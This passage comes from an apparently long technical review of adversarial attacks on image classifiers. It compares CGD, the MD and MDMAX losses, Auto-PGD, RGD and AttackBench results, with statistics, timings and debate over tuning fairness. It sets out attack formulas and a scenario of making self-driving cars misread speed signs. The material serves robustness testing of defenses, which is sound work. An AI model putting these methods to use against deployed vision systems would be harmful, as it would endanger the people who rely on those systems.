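The "rest of CGD" includes more than the penalty. CGD also replaces Auto-PGD's sign steps and automatic step sizes with the Adam optimizer, and it has a threshold that Lin and colleagues tuned. They didn't test these changes one at a time, so some of the gain could come from Adam. The penalty could even reduce the number of successes, with Adam more than making up the difference. Testing an attack that used Adam and the MD loss but still clipped would have shown whether the penalty itself helps.

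### The statistical tests

Gains this small could be due to chance, so Lin and colleagues compared the attacks image by image with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each image, they counted an attack's successes over all starting points and targets, which gives a score from 0 to 20 on CIFAR10 and from 0 to 25 on ImageNet. The test ranks the differences between two attacks' scores by size, then checks whether the ranks of the images that favour CGD add up to more than would be expected if CGD were no better.

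They ran this test for each of the 16 combinations of model and distance limit. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 16 and required a p-value below 0.003125.

CGD significantly outperformed the best earlier loss in all 16 settings. The largest p-value was 0.00002.

CGD was significantly better than Auto-PGD with the MD loss in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The five exceptions were HLM19 at both limits, WZY+20 and SWM+20 at 8/255, and DSL+20 at 16/255. The results for CRS+19 and WXW20 at 8/255 were only narrowly significant, with p-values that round to 0.003. Both ImageNet results were clearly significant, although the leads were only about two and four images in 50,000. With this many images, the test can detect a difference too small to matter much in practice.

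Lin and colleagues also report that CGD found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the MD loss in 139 of the 140 CIFAR10 sets at 16/255. The 20 sets for each model use the same images and targets and differ only in their starting points, so this count is weaker evidence than it sounds. On DSL+20, CGD must have won at least 19 of the 20 sets, yet the image-by-image test gives a p-value of 0.09. CGD's lead on these images is stable across starting points, but it might not hold on other images.

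### Time per attack

CGD was also faster, taking on average 11.4–18.8% less time than the versions of Auto-PGD. Lin and colleagues timed each attack on batches of 512 CIFAR10 images or 10 ImageNet images, repeating the measurement 30 times for each CIFAR10 model and 100 times for each ImageNet model.

| Model | Auto-PGD, four losses | CGD |
|---|---|---|
| WRK20 | 17.0–17.7 s | 14.5 s |
| DSL+20 | 26.4–26.9 s | 22.0 s |
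| WZY+20 | 116.2–117.1 s | 103.3 s |
| ImageNet, either model | 7.7–7.8 s | 6.4 s |

The four losses take almost exactly the same time in Auto-PGD, so CGD's time saving must come from something other than its loss. Lin and colleagues don't explain it. All the attacks had the same maximum number of iterations, so the saving most likely comes from the work within each iteration, such as Auto-PGD's bookkeeping for its step sizes.

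These times exclude the grid search for CGD's settings. On WZY+20, CGD saves about 13 seconds per batch, or a little over four minutes across the 20 batches of the CIFAR10 test set. Trying one combination of settings on one batch takes 103 seconds, so a modest search with three values for each of the three settings would take 27 trials and about 46 minutes. CGD would make up that time only after ten or eleven passes through the test set. Lin and colleagues made 40 passes per model, but someone testing a new defense once would lose time.

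### Did tuning give CGD an unfair advantage?

The grid search takes time and, more seriously, may make the comparison unfair. Lin and colleagues chose CGD's starting threshold separately for each model, while Auto-PGD used the same automatic rules for all of them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list extra tuning among the practices that unfairly favor more resource-intensive attacks. Cinà and colleagues also complain, in their work on AttackBench, that researchers regularly show new attacks beating older ones under unequal settings and computing budgets. AttackBench runs every attack with its default settings and a fixed budget of 2,000 passes through the model.

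Lin and colleagues reply that white-box attackers may tune their attacks, and the literature on testing defenses supports them. Carlini and colleagues warn that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those settings were chosen for older defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses that had already been tested against attacks designed for them. They concluded that such attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defense.

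Lin and colleagues compared a tuned CGD with an untuned Auto-PGD, so some of CGD's lead may reflect the extra effort. Tuning CGD is reasonable because an attacker could do it too, but the same attacker could also tune Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein acknowledge that Auto-PGD has adjustable parameters, which they fixed so that users wouldn't have to choose them.

The grid search results suggest that this advantage was limited on most models. Six of the seven CIFAR10 models shared the same best settings, so using these as defaults would have given the same results on those six. The exception, DSL+20, needed a higher threshold, and it is also the model where the rest of CGD added the most at 8/255. Lin and colleagues don't report CGD's results on DSL+20 with the common settings, which would show how much a tester loses by skipping the search.

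They also don't say which images they used for the search. If these came from the test set, CGD's results could be slightly too good, because the settings would partly fit the images used to measure its success. The effect is probably small on CIFAR10, with three settings and 10,000 images. It could matter more on ImageNet, where the rest of CGD adds only two to four images per set.

None of this affects the MD loss. Auto-PGD with the MD loss needed no more tuning than Auto-PGD with the older losses, and it still beat the best of them on average in all 16 settings.

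## What the attack adds to the testing of defenses

A new attack improves the testing of a defense if it fools the model on images where existing attacks fail. Success rates alone can't show this, because two attacks with the same rate may succeed on different images. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how much their five attacks overlapped in the images on which they succeeded.

### Images that only one attack fooled

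CGD missed some images on which other attacks succeeded. On every CIFAR10 model at 16/255, each of the five attacks succeeded on some images where the other four failed. The table gives the average number of such images per 10,000.

| Attack | DSL+20, 16/255 | Other six models, 16/255 | DSL+20, 8/255 | Other six models, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, CE loss | 21 | 1–5 | 11 | 0 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 79 | 7–14 | 24 | 1 |
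| Auto-PGD, CW loss | 9 | 8–16 | 3 | 1 |
| Auto-PGD, MD loss | 24 | 8–21 | 9 | 1–3 |
| CGD | 79 | 40–65 | 49 | 6–18 |

Each figure is also the number of images a tester would gain by adding that attack to the other four. At 16/255, adding CGD raises the combined success rate by 0.40 to 0.79 percentage points. At 8/255, it raises the rate by 0.49 points on DSL+20, 0.18 on WRK20 and less than 0.1 on the other five models.

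The DLR result on DSL+20 is a good reason to use several attacks, since a tester who used only the strongest would miss some adversarial examples that a weaker one finds. At 16/255, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss had the fewest successes of the five attacks, but it found 79 adversarial examples that the other four missed. CGD also found 79 that no other attack did.

Some of this variety comes from the attacks' random starts. Lin and colleagues found that the same attack fools the model on a slightly different set of images from each start, and their overlap counts compare single runs. A second run of Auto-PGD might have succeeded on some of the images credited to CGD alone, but they don't report how many.

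Two of their ImageNet counts can't both be right. At 8/255 they list 43 images that only CGD fooled, but their pairwise comparison shows only 13 on which CGD succeeded and Auto-PGD with the MD loss failed. Any image that only CGD fooled must be among those 13.

### The untargeted variant

RobustBench ranks defenses by untargeted robust accuracy, so an attack on one random target class doesn't fit its test directly. For an untargeted version of CGD, Lin and colleagues kept the boundary loss and replaced the MD loss with a variant of the CW loss:

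$$L_{CW^*} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_y + \delta - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i\big)$$

This loss is the true class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, and it drops to zero when any wrong class scores higher than the true one. In the earlier example, "cat" starts at 6 and "dog" at 5, so the loss is 1. Once "cat" has fallen to 3, the model predicts "dog" and the loss is zero, although an attack aimed at "frog" would not yet have succeeded.

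They ran this version on the seven CIFAR10 models from five random starts, which gives 35 sets of 10,000 images at each distance limit. CGD beat the next best attack, Auto-PGD with the same loss, in 28 of the 35 sets at 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255.

This comparison is cleaner than the targeted one in one respect, because both attacks use the same loss and CGD's lead must therefore come from its other parts. It still doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the Adam optimizer. As in the targeted test, these parts help more consistently at the larger limit.

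CGD's average gain over the previous best attack is 0.3–2%, again in relative terms. If Auto-PGD fools a model on 4,000 of 10,000 images, CGD would fool it on 12 to 80 more images and lower its robust accuracy by 0.12 to 0.8 points. The five sets for each model also share the same images, and Lin and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the targeted attacks.

Lin et al. compared the untargeted version of CGD only with Auto-PGD. AutoAttack also includes a targeted attack that tries several wrong classes for each image, so these results don't show whether CGD would change a model's place on the RobustBench leaderboard. CGD, with its threshold tuned for each model, also hasn't met RobustBench's conditions for replacing AutoAttack.

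### When any of several classes will do

Some attackers want an input misclassified as any of several chosen classes, rather than as one particular class or as just any wrong one. CGD's five creators returned to this problem with Neo Eyal in Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023). *Group-based Robustness* describes an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly. The attacker succeeds if a car reads a 120 km/h sign as any of seven others: stop, no entry, no vehicles, or a limit of 20, 30, 50 or 60.

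Ordinary test scores are poor predictors of resistance to such an attacker. Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several traffic-sign models, varying only the random starting weights. A copy's resistance to the braking attack was at most weakly correlated with its accuracy, targeted robustness or untargeted robustness, with coefficients mostly between −0.4 and 0.4.

The thorough way to measure this resistance is to run a separate targeted attack for every acceptable class and count a success if any of them works. With 50 acceptable classes, that means 50 attacks per image. The Minimal Difference Maximum (MDMAX) loss needs only one:

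$$L_{MDMAX} = \sum_{i \notin T} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i + \delta - \max_{t \in T} Z_t\big)$$

*T* is the set of acceptable classes. This is the MD loss with the single target replaced by whichever acceptable class currently has the highest logit. Suppose two acceptable classes have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, and two other classes have 2.6 and 2.5. The loss is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the attack raises the logit that is at 2.0. If the second acceptable class overtakes the first during the search, the attack raises the second class's logit instead.

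With 50 acceptable classes and an ℓ∞ limit, the times for a batch of ten ImageNet images were:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| A separate attack for every class | 280.89 s |
| One attack on a randomly chosen class | 5.61 s |
| One attack with the MDMAX loss | 5.06 s |

The thorough method can save time by stopping as soon as one attack succeeds. When Lin and colleagues ran it this way, attacking one image at a time, it still took 148 seconds per image, about 38 times as long as the 3.9 seconds with MDMAX.

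The saving can lower the success rate. On ImageNet, with 10 to 50 acceptable classes, the success rate was 0.62 to 1.15 times that of the thorough method. This range covers both MDMAX and a second new loss, so the lowest ratio may not be MDMAX's. Ratios above 1 are possible because the attack can change its target partway, which none of the separate attacks can do. The new losses succeeded 7 to 42 times as often as attacking one random class.

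Losing up to 38% of the successes would make a defense look noticeably better than it is. A tester could still use MDMAX as a first pass and run the thorough method only on the images where MDMAX fails.

Lin and colleagues also used the MD loss to decide which attacks to try first. In their example, a group of burglars must impersonate several bank employees to open a vault. One pass of each burglar's photograph through the model gives the MD loss for every employee, and the burglars begin with the burglar–employee pairs that have the lowest loss. In tests under the ℓ∞ limit, with ImageNet classes standing in for people, the best such ranking needed 1.3–9.4% as many attempts as a random order.

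For all the attacks with distance limits on images, CGD's creators ran these losses in Auto-PGD instead of CGD, which kept CGD's loss but left out its penalty. They called Auto-PGD the strongest attack they knew of that didn't require tuning for each model. Leaving out the penalty doesn't mean that it had failed, since tuning it for hundreds of traffic-sign models would have been a lot of work. Anyone who tests many defenses has the same problem with tuning.

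### Raw gradients without a penalty

Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), the attack that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, shares two ideas with CGD. It uses the size of the gradient, and it lets the working changes exceed the distance limit. It has no penalty to bring them back. If *u* is the unclipped change to the image, each step is

$$u_{n+1} = u_n + \alpha \nabla L\big(x + \mathrm{clip}(u_n), y\big)$$

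The attack is untargeted, so it raises the loss for the true class *y*. If a colour value goes far past the limit, it stays at the limit in the clipped image until enough opposing gradients bring it back, whereas in PGD a single opposing step moves it off the limit. RGD therefore keeps a record of how strongly earlier gradients pushed each value outward.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that uses raw gradients and clips after every step. This helps fill a gap in the CGD experiments, which never changed the clipping alone. The table gives robust accuracy after seven steps on two defenses that CGD was also tested against. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

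| Defense and limit | PGD | Raw gradient with clipping | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSL+20, 8/255 | 52.64% | 53.98% | 52.56% |
| DSL+20, 16/255 | 37.53% | 40.93% | 37.19% |
| WRK20, 8/255 | 47.45% | 47.50% | 47.31% |
| WRK20, 16/255 | 13.32% | 14.98% | 12.99% |

When an attack uses raw gradients, leaving its working perturbation unclipped lowers robust accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 points. But the resulting attack, RGD, beats ordinary PGD, which clips and uses only gradient signs, by just 0.08 to 0.34 points. Clipping seems to weaken attacks that use raw gradients much more than those that use signs. An attack that uses gradient size may therefore need to avoid clipping mainly to match PGD.

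Yang and colleagues attribute this to the number of colour values that reach the limit. On another CIFAR10 model, seven PGD steps brought 86.9% of the values to the limit, compared with 59.1% for raw gradients with clipping. But that number isn't all that matters, because RGD produced the strongest attack of the three with 70.6% of the values at the limit.

RGD's lead over PGD shrinks as the number of steps grows, and CGD ran for 100 steps. In a longer test, Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps. On WRK20 at 16/255, robust accuracy fell from 9.63% to 9.58%. The largest drop on any of the eleven models was 0.33 percentage points.

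Yang and colleagues neither cite nor test CGD. They write that later attacks based on PGD all use the sign function, although CGD, published a year earlier, uses it only in the first step. Their results give some independent support to the idea of dropping the sign function, but not to CGD's penalty.

### One budget for every attack

AttackBench gives every attack the same budget, so it could have provided a direct test, but CGD is not among the 102 implementations that Cinà and colleagues compared.

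They ranked attacks by a measure they call optimality. For each attack, they plotted a model's robust accuracy against the distance limit and measured the area under the curve, $A$. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{flat}} - A}{A_{\text{flat}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where $A_{\text{flat}}$ is the area if accuracy never fell, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the area when every image gets the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better on any image.

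Under the ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD ranked first and second with 97.6% and 97.5%, ahead of an older sign-based attack with 94.6%. CGD's main competitor was therefore strong. No attack reached 100%, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that testers should combine attacks. The overlap counts also support this.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack, the most similar to CGD in its use of a penalty and Adam, was among the five worst ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR10, with 62.5%. This is only weak evidence against CGD, because the Carlini-Wagner attack had to search for a penalty weight, which CGD doesn't do, within 2,000 passes through the model, far fewer than it normally uses.

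Two other findings bear on CGD's design. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, which casts some doubt on how useful the gradient's size is. The choice of loss may also matter a great deal. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in its original code and 97% in another library, and Cinà and colleagues point out that the first used cross-entropy and the second used the DLR loss.

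AttackBench accepts new attacks without changes to their code, but CGD would run under tighter conditions there than in its own paper. For an attack with a fixed perturbation limit, AttackBench tries ten limits to find the smallest one that works, which leaves about 200 passes for each. Each CGD iteration takes three passes, one forward and one backward for the working image and one forward for the rounded copy. CGD could therefore run about 66 iterations instead of the paper's 100, and it would use one default threshold for all models.

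### Newer attacks that still clip

Another attack from the same 2022 conference improved on Auto-PGD by changing only the search direction. Auto Conjugate Gradient, introduced in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022), adds a multiple of the previous direction to the current gradient, and recalculates that multiple at every step from how the gradient has changed. It then takes the sign and clips, as Auto-PGD does, and uses the same step-size rules.

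Yamamura and colleagues' attack found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 RobustBench models when both attacks used the CW loss. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, the difference ranged from −0.21 to 1.01 percentage points with five starts each. These gains are about as small as CGD's, but they hold on many more models, and the attack needed no new settings.

Yamamura and colleagues attribute their attack's results to a wider search, since it switched between wrong classes more often than Auto-PGD did. Lin and colleagues saw such switching as a problem in a targeted attack, because the target class never became the model's top prediction. Trying several classes can help an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class.

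*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, replaces the sign step with adaptive scaling but keeps the projection. It also has a different purpose, which is to make adversarial examples on one model that fool another. This helps attackers who can't see the target model's weights. Success depends on both models, so it doesn't rank defenses the way a white-box test does.

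Plain PGD also remains hard to beat by much. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench's ensemble finds, and that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD. The paper's contribution is to make PGD faster. PGD with a fixed step chooses each move from the current image alone, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves forever. Stopping at that point gives exactly the same result with up to 96% less computation.

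These cycles resemble the problem that Lin and colleagues saw in clipping. The gradient points toward an adversarial example beyond the limit, and clipping sends the image back and forth between the same few points. But the cycles often occur when no adversarial example exists within the limit, and then a penalty wouldn't find one either.
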